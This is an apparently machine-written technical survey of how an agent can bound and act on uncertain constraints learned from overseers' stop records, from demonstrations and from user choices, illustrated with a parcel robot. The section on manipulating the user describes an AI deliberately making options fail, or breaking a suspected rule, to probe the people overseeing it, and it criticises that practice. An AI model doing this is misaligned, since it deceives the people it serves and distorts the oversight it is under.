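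The main practical drawback is that someone has to know the expert's goal. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose on every robot, to about two to six times their previous level. The KKT conditions depend on which small changes would increase the reward, and a network can get these wrong even if it predicts rewards accurately.

### Several overseers with one rule

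The bounds on corridor B were wide because nobody watched 60% of the runs. A second overseer can narrow them. Suppose a lottery assigns each run through B to Ana or Ben, who enforce the same rule, catch every violation in the runs they watch, and stop the robot for no other reason. Ana watches 40% of her runs and stops 6% of all her runs, which gives the same bounds as before, 0.06 and 0.66. Ben watches 90% of his runs and stops 12% of all his runs, which gives 0.12 and 0.22.

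Because of the lottery, the violating share $P(V)$ is the same for Ana's runs as for Ben's. It must therefore lie within the bounds for every overseer $z$ at once:

$$\max_z P(\text{stop} \mid z) \;\le\; P(V) \;\le\; \min_z \big[P(\text{stop} \mid z) + P(\text{unwatched} \mid z)\big].$$

For Ana and Ben, this gives 0.12 to 0.22. Ana's record adds nothing, because Ben's bounds lie inside hers. But an overseer who watches little can still help. Suppose a third overseer, Cleo, watches only 20% of her runs but chooses the ones where the floor looks wet, and stops 16% of all her runs. Her own bounds are 0.16 and 0.96, and combining them with Ben's narrows the range to between 0.16 and 0.22. Overseers can raise the lower bound by choosing the right runs to watch, and reduce the upper bound by watching nearly all of them.

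Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive the same bounds for cases such as bail, where courts assign defendants to judges roughly at random and some judges release more people than others. They prove the bounds are tight, so every value between them is compatible with the data. In a record of stops, a watched run again corresponds to a released defendant.

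#### When the bounds don't overlap

If Ben had stopped 70% of his runs, his bounds would be 0.70 and 0.80. These don't overlap with Ana's, so at least one assumption must be false. Perhaps Ben has a stricter rule or stops the robot for being slow, or Ana misses violations, or someone has been giving Ben the night runs. The records don't show which. Having a second overseer still helps, because Ana's record alone could not have revealed the problem.

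Overlapping bounds are weaker evidence. If Ana objected only to wet floors and Ben only to speed, their bounds could still easily overlap, and the combined range would describe neither person's rule.

#### From a range to a number

Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which the violating share is point identified. For two overseers, their formula is the difference in stop rates divided by the difference in watching rates:

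$$P(V) = \frac{0.12 - 0.06}{0.90 - 0.40} = 0.12.$$

To see why this might work, suppose Ben watches every run that Ana would, plus another 50 of every 100 runs. If he makes 6 more stops per 100 runs than she does, then 6 of those 50 extra runs, or 12%, break the rule. The formula assumes that 12% of all runs do. More exactly, the gap between Ben's and Ana's chances of watching a run must be uncorrelated with the run's chance of breaking the rule. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct if and only if this condition holds, and they consider it too strong for many applications.

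It is demanding here. If the violating share is 0.12, Ben's stops account for every violation, so the 10% of runs he didn't watch contained none. Few safety engineers would accept that based on a formula alone.

The cautious approach can also work better in practice. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes, simulated ten loan officers who each approved only some of them, and hid the outcomes of the rest. Classifiers trained to predict repayment well in the worst case within the bounds were more accurate than those trained on the point estimates, even when the simulation satisfied the condition for point identification. The researchers suggest that the point estimates did worse because their formula divides one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable.

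#### Too many overseers and too few runs

Taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound causes a problem in small samples. Suppose ten overseers all resemble Ben, and each has 100 runs. By chance, the highest of their ten stop rates will average about 17% instead of 12%, and the lowest of their ten upper bounds will average about 16% instead of 22%. The combined range will often look empty, wrongly suggesting that an assumption had failed.

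Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, solve this by adjusting each estimated bound for its own sampling error before taking the maximum or minimum. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) explains that a corrected upper bound is at least as likely to be too high as too low, and the reverse holds for a corrected lower bound. An agent should use the corrected bounds before concluding that its overseers disagree.

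### Testing how a person perceives events

So far Ana and Ben have noticed every violation they watched. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how hard it can be to tell from behaviour whether someone perceives events correctly. They study a user choosing among options rather than an overseer with a stop button. Each option succeeds with some unknown probability, and the user chooses repeatedly. Each time, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs, picks the option with the highest rate, and updates those beliefs after seeing the result. An AI system sees the choices but not the results.

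A user with a static bias misreads results at fixed rates, seeing a real success as a success with probability $u$ and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ then seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user makes choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased user who has the same initial beliefs and whose options actually succeed at the rates $\nu$. The proof goes one choice at a time. If the two users have the same beliefs, they are equally likely to pick each option and then equally likely to see a success, so their beliefs continue to match. For example, with $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$, a biased user whose options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time acts like an unbiased user whose options succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time.

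The two explanations are observationally equivalent, so no method that uses only the choices can distinguish them better than chance. In simulations with 10,000 histories of each kind and up to 800 choices per history, several classifiers, including the theoretically best one, were right 50% of the time.

#### Making an option fail

The second kind of bias, confirmation bias, depends on what the user already believes. A user with this bias always recognises a success but tends to mistake a failure for one, more often the more confident they are in the option. Such a user can get stuck on an inferior option permanently. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone.

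An active test can provably detect the bias. The AI system keeps the user on a favoured option for a number of rounds and makes it fail every time, then lets the user choose freely. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one mistakes failures for successes and picks it again. If the user was confident enough in the option beforehand, this single choice identifies the bias with any desired reliability after a finite number of failures.

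The theory guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after 260 rounds, but in simulation about 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types well. A gentler version lets users choose freely throughout and makes the option fail whenever they pick it. This version took 27 rounds, but unbiased users faced an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1 because they soon switched to something else.

The test can fail completely for static bias. If a user sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for one ($v = 0$), a forced failure looks the same to them as to an unbiased user, so the two explanations remain equivalent. If $v$ is above zero, forced failures break the equivalence, but Biechy and colleagues don't establish how many are needed. The gentler version can fail even for confirmation bias. At one of the weaker settings, it didn't reach the target within 600 rounds, while the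 forced version took about 24.

The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as the observer. It did no better than chance when it saw only the choices. When it also saw the record of forced failures, its verdicts were right at most 68% of the time, although its confidence scores ranked biased users above unbiased ones much more reliably. The record therefore contained useful evidence, but the model set a poor threshold for calling a user biased.

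#### The objection to manipulating the user

An AI system that makes things go wrong to see how someone reacts is deceiving the person whose wishes it is supposed to serve. Biechy and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users and make them lose trust in the system, and that the gentler version doesn't solve the problem of consent. They also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They would allow such tests only in low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part.

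Manipulation also damages the evidence. The simulated users respond to failure only by changing their beliefs, but a real person might abandon an option out of annoyance or stick with it because they suspected a trick. The observer would then be measuring reactions to its own interference. The same problem arises when a robot breaks a suspected rule to see whether anyone stops it. The overseer may watch more closely afterward, so later runs without a stop could not be interpreted in the same way as earlier ones.

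Overseers could be tested more honestly, though the paper's idea concerned users and applying it to overseers is an extension. Ben could agree to have simulated violations mixed into the runs on his screen without being told which they are. If he stops 180 of 200 simulated violations, his miss rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. If his employer had previously known only that he missed at most half of all violations, and he makes no false stops, the upper bound on the violating share in B would fall from 0.34 to about 0.24, without the robot breaking any rule. This assumes that the simulated violations are as easy to spot as real ones and that Ben doesn't pay more attention because he knows some runs are tests.

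## How should an agent choose when several constraints remain possible?

A robot often has to act before it has enough evidence to know what it may do. Suppose a new door lets the parcel robot reach the storeroom through E alone in seven minutes, three minutes faster than the detour through A and B. Its record contains no evidence about whether E is allowed. The robot can spend a minute asking the overseer before it chooses a route. If E is forbidden, the overseer counts a trip through it as 20 minutes worse than the detour.

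The table gives each action's payoff in minutes saved compared with the detour. It also gives each action's regret, which is how far its payoff falls short of the best the robot could have achieved had it known the truth.

| Action | Payoff if E is allowed | Payoff if E is forbidden | Regret if allowed | Regret if forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour through A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Shortcut through E | 3 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
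| Ask first | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

### Six rules for one choice

An agent that acts on the posterior mode takes the shortcut, because the most probable regions allow E under the earlier prior of 0.1 for each corridor. This rule is simple, since any ordinary planner can work with a single region. But such an agent never asks, whichever region it picks, because it treats the answer as known and so has nothing to gain from asking.

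Maximising posterior expected value uses the whole posterior. If E is forbidden with probability $p$, the detour pays 0 and the other two actions pay on average

$$\text{shortcut: } 3(1-p) - 20p = 3 - 23p, \qquad \text{ask: } 2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p.$$

The shortcut is best if $p$ is below 0.05, asking is best from there up to 2/3, and the detour is best above that. With a prior of 0.1, asking saves an average of 1.7 minutes over the detour, and the shortcut saves 0.7. No rule does better on average if the probability is right, but here the probability is only the prior, and runs along the old routes give no evidence for revising it.

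An agent can instead stay in the surely allowed region, which requires neither a probability nor an estimate of how bad a violation would be. This rules out the shortcut but leaves the other two actions open, because a robot that asks enters E only with permission.

Under maximin, a rule that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the robot chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 0 for the detour, −20 for the shortcut and −1 for asking, so the robot takes the detour, even though asking could save two minutes at the risk of losing one.

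Under minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage proposed, the agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far an action falls short of the best one under a given constraint, so a missed opportunity counts as a loss, just as a violation does. The largest regrets of the three actions are 3, 20 and 1, and the robot asks because asking has the 1.

The last rule, Γ-minimax, uses a set of priors, Γ, and picks the action whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest. Suppose the designers are confident only that $p$ lies between 0.01 and 0.5. The lowest expected payoffs are then 0 for the detour, −8.5 for the shortcut and 0.5 for asking, so the robot asks. If $p$ could be as high as 0.8, the expected payoff from asking could fall to −0.4, and the robot would take the detour. The rule reduces to expected value when the set contains a single prior and to maximin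 when it contains every possible prior. Under a version that uses expected regret, the robot asks unless the whole range for $p$ lies below 0.05 or above 2/3.

### When the bounds are enough

The choice between these rules doesn't always matter. Suppose a shortcut with the same payoffs runs through a corridor where the violating share is between 0.06 and 0.66, as in corridor B, and the overseer checks the floor before answering. Asking has the highest expected payoff for any probability of violation between 0.05 and 2/3, which covers the whole range, so the agent doesn't need to choose a prior. The margins are thin at both ends. At 0.06, the expected payoff is 1.82 minutes for asking and 1.62 for the shortcut. At 0.66, it is 0.02 for asking and 0 for the detour.

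If the overseer may make mistakes within the earlier limits, the bounds widen to 0.02 and 0.72. The shortcut would then be better at the low end and the detour at the high end. Asking could fall short of the best action by at most 0.6 minutes on average, compared with about 2.5 for the detour and 13.6 for the shortcut. An agent should therefore find the thresholds at which its preferred action changes and compare them with the bounds before its designers debate probabilities.

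### Why maximin can ignore the data

Most research on choosing under partial identification concerns a policymaker who must either adopt a new policy or keep the old one. We can apply it to the robot by treating the shortcut as the new policy and the detour as the old one.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that maximin can favor the old policy regardless of the data when the old policy's worst result could occur in a case where the new policy is no better. For example, suppose the robot is about to receive a log of ten runs that an older robot made through E. The overseer never makes a false stop, but misses each violation with probability one half. A sensible plan is to take the shortcut if all ten runs finished, and the detour otherwise. If E is allowed, this plan saves three minutes. If E is forbidden,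 all ten runs finish with probability 1/1,024, so the plan loses about 0.02 minutes on average. Under maximin, the robot would choose the detour over this plan, because the detour never loses anything. Under minimax regret, it would choose the plan over the detour, because the plan's largest regret is about 0.02 minutes and the detour's is 3 minutes.

Maximin also depends on having a safe option. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both policies could turn out arbitrarily badly, every rule is typically a maximin rule. If the overseer might also forbid A or B, the detour's worst payoff would be −20, the same as the shortcut's, and maximin would no longer favor the detour.

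A weaker test for discarding bad rules is admissibility, which a rule passes if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. When the data identify the benefit of the new policy, up to normally distributed sampling error, the only rules that pass are those that adopt the policy once the estimate exceeds some threshold. But if the data leave open whether the benefit is positive or negative, every rule passes, because adopting the policy more often helps if the benefit is positive and hurts if it is negative. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether a shortcut is better than the only detour could choose between them by the day of the week and still pass.

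If the agent can ask, however, asking is better than entering E with any probability between 0.05 and 2/3 and otherwise taking the detour, both when E is allowed and when it is forbidden. This eliminates strategies such as the Tuesday rule, which enters E on one day in seven.

### Minimax regret and the toss of a coin

Suppose nobody is there to answer the robot's question. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, gives a formula for the minimax-regret choice between two actions when the agent may choose at random. Let $U$ and $L$ be the highest and lowest possible gains from taking the first action instead of the second, with $U$ above zero and $L$ below it. The agent takes the first action with probability

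$$\frac{U}{U-L}.$$

For the shortcut, $U = 3$ and $L = -20$, so the robot enters E with probability 3/23, or about 13%. The expected regret is then $3 \times 20/23$ if E is allowed and $20 \times 3/23$ if it is forbidden. Both equal about 2.6 minutes, which is lower than the detour's largest regret of 3. If the robot can ask, asking gives a better expected result than the coin in both cases. Asking also has a lower largest regret than any such coin as long as the question takes less than 2.6 minutes.

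#### Adding sampling error

Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, finds a rule that is exactly minimax-regret in finite samples among all possible ways of using the data. The result covers a broad class of choices between two policies in which the data have normal errors of known size and the unknown quantities lie in a convex set that is symmetric around zero.

The simplest case, which Stoye had solved earlier, has a single estimate. For the robot, let $Y$ be an estimate from another building of the average number of minutes that a type of shortcut saves, after deducting the cost of any violations. Its standard error is $\sigma$, and the true saving in this building may differ from the one in the other building by up to $k$. If $k$ is at most about $1.25\sigma$, the rule takes the shortcut whenever $Y$ is positive. If $k$ is larger, it takes the shortcut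 with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt{2k^2/\pi - \sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This amounts to adding random noise to the estimate and following the sign of the result.

Yata explains the randomness by imagining an opponent who picks the true state. When the data are precise, this opponent can predict the choice of a rule that follows the sign of $Y$. The opponent can set the saving in the other building slightly above zero, so that the robot almost certainly takes the shortcut, and set the saving in this building close to $-k$. With $k = 10\sigma$, the largest regret is about $7.9\sigma$ for following the sign and $5\sigma$ for the optimal rule. The difference shrinks quickly as the two buildings become more alike. With $k = 2\sigma$, the figures are $1.05\sigma$ and $\sigma$, so following the sign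 instead of randomizing raises the largest regret by only about 5%.

#### Many optimal rules

Once $k$ is large enough to call for randomising, Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many rules have the same smallest largest regret. One alternative to Yata's rule raises the probability in a straight line from 0 at $Y = -\rho$ to 1 at $Y = \rho$, where $\rho$ solves

$$\rho = k\big(1 - 2\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)\big).$$

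Any mixture of the two rules is also optimal. With $\sigma = 1$ and $k = 2$, $\rho$ is about 1.88 and the rules give these probabilities of taking the shortcut:

| Estimate $Y$ | Yata's rule | Straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 77% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% |

A designer who has settled on minimax regret must therefore still choose between optimal rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line rule, which they prove randomises over the narrowest range of estimates in a broad class of optimal rules. It randomises only when the estimated bounds, $Y - k$ and $Y + k$, lie on either side of zero.

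The straight-line rule also gives a breakdown level, like the one for unwatched runs. If the estimate is one standard error above zero, the robot can take the shortcut without tossing a coin as long as the two buildings differ by at most 1.46 standard errors. The bounds alone would support the shortcut only up to a difference of one standard error.

Minimax regret can also give a definite answer in practice. Yata applied it to a programme in Burkina Faso that built schools in 132 villages. The education ministry had scored 293 nominated villages and chosen the highest-ranking ones, so the data gave only bounds on the effect of schools in villages below the cutoff. For a plausible range of assumptions about how quickly school enrolment changes with the score, the minimax regret choice was not to build in the top 20% of the villages that had missed out, because building there would not be cost-effective.

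### Learning what the data can show

An agent can also average over the quantities that the data can identify and guard against the worst case only for what the data leave open, as Christensen and colleagues do. For each plausible value of the identified quantities, they find each action's largest regret over the identified set. They then average these largest regrets over a posterior or bootstrap distribution and choose the action with the lowest average.

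Suppose the payoffs are those of the shortcut through E, but the rule depends on conditions that vary from run to run. An ideal overseer has watched some runs through the corridor and stopped none. The designers believe that the violation rate in unwatched runs is no lower than in watched runs and at most two percentage points higher. A simple approach, which econometricians call a plug-in rule, treats the estimated rate of zero in watched runs as the true rate. The probability of a violation in the next unwatched run would then be between 0 and 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05, so the robot takes the shortcut.

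The averaging method accounts for how many runs the overseer watched. The table uses a uniform prior on the rate in watched runs.

| Watched runs, none stopped | Average largest regret: shortcut | Ask first | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 2.78 |

The robot asks after 10 runs without a stop and takes the shortcut after 100. Ten such runs are weak evidence because, under this prior, the watched rate is still more likely than not to exceed 0.05. The method needs a prior only for the watched rate, not for the gap between watched and unwatched runs, and more runs can correct that prior.

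Christensen and colleagues prove that plug-in rules can perform worse than their own rules, even in large samples. A bound is often the highest or lowest of several estimates, and a small error can change which estimate that is. When the researchers used 14 randomised trials of job-training schemes to decide whether to offer training to new groups, the two methods disagreed about some of them.

### Plans made before and after seeing the data

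An agent can choose a plan in advance, or wait for the data and then pick the best action. The two approaches are equivalent if the agent has a single prior, but they can lead to different actions if it has a set of priors.

Suppose half of overseers are strict and half are lenient, and the robot is about to receive a log that will reveal which kind it has. Records from similar buildings show that half of all corridors like E are off limits, but not how that share differs between strict and lenient overseers. If the robot plans to ask regardless of what the log shows, it will gain $2 - 3 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ minutes on average, however the forbidden corridors are divided between the two kinds of overseer, and no other plan guarantees a higher average.

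If the log shows that the overseer is strict, the worst case is that strict overseers always forbid E. Asking would then yield −1, so the robot takes the detour. If the log shows that the overseer is lenient, the worst case is that lenient overseers always forbid E, and the robot again takes the detour. It abandons the plan whatever it learns. But the two worst cases cannot both be true, because then every corridor like E would be off limits.

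*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) explains that an agent that applies Γ-minimax after seeing the data can use a different worst-case prior for each result. Averaged over the results, these priors may amount to a belief that the agent had ruled out at the start. In Lim's example, a decision-maker believes that a policy's average effect is zero, and a signal shows with accuracy $q$ whether the effect is positive or negative. Always approving the policy has a worst expected loss of 0 when judged before the signal. If the decision-maker instead works out the worst expected loss after each signal, it averages $2q - 1$, so the policy looks worse the more accurate the signal is.

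Lim proves that this cannot happen if and only if the agent may choose its beliefs about what the data leave open separately for each value of what the data can identify. The figure of one half violated this condition by linking beliefs about strict and lenient overseers. The method of Christensen and colleagues meets it by allowing anything within each identified set. Even then, noisy data can make the two approaches choose differently, because the worst case after seeing the data can still vary with the result. Lim regards that as genuine caution, since it doesn't bring back beliefs the agent had excluded. Where the condition fails, Lim recommends choosing the plan in advance.

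*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) works out both approaches for a set of priors that satisfies the condition. The approaches still generally lead to different choices. When the agent may randomise and the data leave open which policy is better, the best choice after seeing the data is also a coin toss, whereas an agent with a single prior never gains by randomising. Because the two approaches can lead to different choices, an agent that replans after every observation may depart from a policy that its designers tested and approved, even if neither the rule nor the priors have changed.

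### How bad can the best choice be?

The earlier test from Skalse and colleagues showed whether the ambiguity in a data source could affect a decision at all. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much it could cost. They study unknown rewards, and call the set of rewards that fit all the feedback the feasible set, $\mathcal{R}$. A use of the reward consists of a set of possible choices $x$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$, which is what choice $x$ would cost if $r$ were the true reward. They choose the $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for this use:

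$$\mathcal{I} = \min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x).$$

Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that these methods give no reason to expect a good result and no estimate of how bad the result could be.

We can apply the same measure to forbidden regions by taking the 12 regions as the feasible set and regret as the loss. The record's uninformativeness is zero for the original delivery job. For the choice about E, it is 1 minute if the robot can ask and 3 minutes if it can neither ask nor toss a coin. If these losses are too large, the designers need more evidence or a weaker guarantee.

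Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest preference, $M$ and $m$, that any feasible reward allows, and reports the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$. The worst possible error is then $(M-m)/2$. They prove that, with enough data, the midpoint and this error both come close to the values that exact knowledge of the policies and environment would give.

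In a small simulation, a person called Alice values the objects on a three-lane road at 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. Rob-ReL has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. It doesn't see her values, only feedback consistent with them from one demonstration and five comparisons.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Alice's true preference for steering right | 0.39 |
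| Range that fits the feedback | −0.62 to 1.02 |
| Rob-ReL's estimate | 0.20 |
| Its largest possible error | 0.82 |
| Largest possible error with an arbitrary feasible reward | about 1.64 |

The midpoint halves the worst-case error, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. An agent that saw only the estimate of 0.20 would correctly conclude that she prefers steering right, but partly by luck. The experiment also used exact knowledge of the policies and the road, so it shows how the method works but doesn't test it with limited data.

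For corridor B, the midpoint of the bounds, 0.36, can be wrong by at most 0.30, while the rate in watched runs, 0.15, can be wrong by as much as 0.51.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that when the task is to report a reward, the most robust answer may lie outside the feasible set. Asking about E is similar, because asking would not be the best action under any of the 12 regions.

### Objections to guarding against the worst case

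Critics of worst-case rules object that the worst case may be very unlikely. If good evidence showed that overseers forbid only one corridor like E in a thousand, the robot would gain 2.98 minutes on average by taking the shortcut and only 2.00 by asking. Under minimax regret, the robot would still ask, because the rule treats every constraint that fits the record alike. The objection is stronger against maximin, which gives up the whole three minutes, while asking never falls more than one minute short of the best choice. Γ-minimax can answer the objection directly. If the designers trust the evidence enough to assume that $p$ is below 0.01, the robot takes the shortcut, and their explicit assumption makes that choice reasonable.

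#### An unused option can change the choice

Regret compares each action with the best one available, so it depends on which actions are available. Suppose the robot could also take a lift, which the overseer certainly allows. If E is forbidden, the lift runs empty and saves the robot four minutes. If E is allowed, other carts going there crowd the lift, and the robot loses three minutes. The lift leaves before the overseer could answer a question.

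| Action | Regret if E is allowed | Regret if E is forbidden | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Ask first | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lift | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the robot must pick a single action by minimax regret, adding the lift changes its choice from asking to taking the detour, even though it doesn't use the lift and the payoffs of asking and of the detour haven't changed. Under expected value or maximin, adding an option never changes the ranking of two existing actions.

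Counting the lift would make a planner that happened to find it behave differently from one that didn't, even on trips where neither used it. This is a problem even if, as one could argue, missing a chance to save four minutes is a real loss. Designers who use minimax regret should therefore fix the list of options in advance and check whether adding or removing any of them changes the choice.

#### Tossing a coin over a violation

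Many overseers would find it unacceptable for a robot to decide at random whether to risk breaking a rule. In public policy, a government can apply the probability as a share of the population, for example by giving a new treatment to 13% of people, which limits its loss whether or not the treatment works. A robot with one corridor and one overseer can't spread the risk this way. Choosing at random would reduce its largest regret by about 23 seconds, but if it made a new random choice before every trip, it would have a 98% chance of entering E at least once in 30 trips.

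Forbidding random choices does not fully solve the problem because, as Montiel Olea and colleagues point out, a rule can imitate a coin flip by depending on irrelevant details of the data, such as the last digit of a measurement. Making the penalty larger doesn't solve it either, because with a penalty of $K$ minutes, the robot enters E with probability $3/(3+K)$, which is never zero.

An overseer who doesn't want the robot to risk a violation can make this a separate requirement. The robot first discards every action that might break the rule, then applies minimax regret to the rest. It chooses asking over the detour, but takes the detour if nobody can answer.

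### No rule is best by every standard

Cui argues that under partial identification a choice can be optimal only relative to a criterion. If the bounds show which action is better, all the usual criteria agree. Otherwise they can conflict. Cui used data on 3,010 young men in the United States to study whether education beyond high school would make each of them more likely to earn at least the median wage. The bounds showed a benefit for only 323. For one man whose bounds did not show which choice was better, a rule based on the best possible outcome favored further education, while maximin and minimax regret favored not pursuing it.

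Analyzing groups separately doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Cui constructs an example in which a treatment benefits two groups, but the data give only bounds on the benefit. Applying minimax regret to bounds for the whole population leads to the correct decision to treat everyone, but applying it to each group's bounds separately leads to wrongly withholding treatment from one group. A robot that applied the rule separately to wet and dry floors, or to day and night, could make a similar mistake.

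Cui suggests asking people about their attitude to risk and building their answers into the rule. One way is the Hurwicz criterion, which gives weight $\alpha$ to an action's best payoff and $1-\alpha$ to its worst. For the choice about E, the robot takes the detour if $\alpha$ is below 1/3, takes the shortcut if $\alpha$ is above 0.95, and asks the overseer for values in between. Few overseers could name their $\alpha$, but most could say whether they would rather answer a one-minute question or have the robot take the longer route. Their answer would also apply to any other undetermined corridor with similar payoffs.

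## What happens when an agent keeps acting and learning on the identified set?

A robot that delivers parcels must decide again each morning whether to take corridor E, and the route it takes today determines what it can learn for tomorrow. Roboticists have built planners for this situation, but these planners learn from demonstrations and collision sensors instead of an overseer's stops.

### Planning with every constraint that fits

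*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) addresses a problem with earlier planners, which allowed only paths that satisfied every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. In a cluttered home, such a path often doesn't exist.

Their method first finds every constraint that fits the demonstrations. It assumes that the forbidden region is a union of boxes, where a list of numbers $\theta$ gives the positions of the boxes' sides, and that the demonstrations at least approximately meet the KKT conditions. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every $\theta$ under which they do. To find $\mathcal{F}$, an algorithm repeatedly finds and removes the largest block of $\theta$ values under which the demonstrations meet the conditions, until none are left. The paper proves that for unions of boxes this takes a finite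 number of rounds and misses no part of $\mathcal{F}$. The set then determines which states are surely allowed and which are surely forbidden.

The method then puts a belief on the set. It treats the demonstrations as equally likely under every constraint that fits them, so Bayes' rule only removes the constraints that don't fit and rescales the prior $p$ over the rest:

$$b(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal{F}} p(\theta')\,d\theta'} \ \text{ for } \theta \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad b(\theta) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

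The same calculation gave the probability of 10/19 that C is forbidden, and the result depends on the prior in the same way. When the researchers switched from a uniform prior to one that favoured larger boxes, the robot's paths became more cautious.

A plan's probability of being safe is the total probability that the planner's belief assigns to the constraints the plan satisfies. The planner can look for the lowest-cost plan whose probability of being safe is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the plan most likely to be safe, or the plan with the lowest ratio of cost to that probability. When the constraints are complicated, the planner uses a random sample from the belief, and the guarantee no longer holds.

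As the robot moves, it senses more of the constraint, rules out possibilities that no longer fit, and changes its plan if the old one now looks unsafe or too inefficient. A laser scan shows which individual points are free, but when the arm bumps into something, its sensors may show only that some point on its hand made contact. A stop by an overseer who may react late gives the same kind of constraint, that at least one of several candidates is forbidden. Such constraints are slow to process. Updating the belief took 1.4 seconds for a laser scan of 30,000 points but 30 minutes for a single bump with 300 candidate points. To save time during a run, the planner can prepare backup plans in advance for each place where the current one might fail.

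#### Three tests

The researchers compared this planner with optimistic ones, which treat undetermined space as open until they learn otherwise, and with one other method in each test.

| Task and measure | Adaptive planner | Optimistic planner | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with an unknown load, violations per run | 0.54 | 9.10 | 1.30 (satisfies as many randomly drawn constraints as it can) |
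| Robot arm beside a shelf, joint movement in radians | 8.19 | 143.31 | 18.24 (has no demonstrations and assumes no boxes) |
| Quadrotor in a maze, control effort | 1.28 | 5.51 | 6.29 (stays in the surely allowed region) |

In the first test, a single demonstration did not establish an obstacle's size or how hard the quadrotor could safely drive its rotors. No path could reach the goal in time and satisfy every possible constraint. The planner selected a path that cleared every possible obstacle but risked exceeding the rotor limit. This path satisfied 69% of the possible constraints, and the planner prepared backups in case it violated the true ones. Over 500,000 trials, the number of violations closely matched the planner's predictions.

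The arm hit an unknown box. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the collision, and the free space the arm had already crossed, so the method added a second box to its model and recomputed the set. A robot could respond the same way to a stop that no region explains, but it would have to decide whether to change the region or the overseer model.

In the maze, five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles but little about their size. The planner avoided a likely dead end and went through one gap that was probably open, keeping backups ready.

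These are good results, but the quadrotor tests favoured the planner. The researchers drew the true constraints uniformly from the set, which is exactly the prior the planner used. Nothing guarantees that the constraints in a real building follow that prior.

### A planner that bounds the chance of violation

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) dropped the assumption about boxes. It models the constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty at every point. The constraint function is at most zero wherever the robot may go. The KKT conditions show where a demonstrator touched the constraint's boundary and which way the boundary faced there, and the Gaussian process estimates the constraint everywhere else.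 The planner extends a path only if the probability that the *whole* path is safe stays above a chosen level, which was 0.9 in the experiments. All the plans the paper shows for a car on hilly ground and a quadrotor near a tree satisfied the true constraint.

The 2020 planner can rule a constraint out completely, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of boxes. The Gaussian process handles complicated shapes better, but it never rules anything out. It gives even points on the demonstrations a small probability of being unsafe. It also learns the constraint once, before planning, and doesn't revise it during a run.

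The next table shows how many states the Gaussian process misclassified, first with its best estimate and then with a safety margin of 2.33 standard deviations. The planner uses the probability for the whole path instead of this margin, but the figures show how much permitted space caution can rule out.

| Task | Wrongly marked safe, without and with margin | Wrongly marked unsafe, without and with margin |
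|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 0.004%, 0% | 0.02%, 4.7% |
| Car on hilly ground | 1.7%, 0.04% | 0.4%, 66% |
| Quadrotor near two boxes | 3.2%, 0.1% | 1.6%, 87% |
| Quadrotor near a tree | 0.6%, 0% | 0.7%, 38% |
| Three-link arm | 1.4%, 0.003% | 0.7%, 73% |

Both planners calculate the 90% chance of safety as an average over the robot's belief. With a prior of 0.1 that each corridor is forbidden, a route through E meets this standard exactly. But if E is forbidden, a robot that uses it unwatched every day breaks the rule every day.

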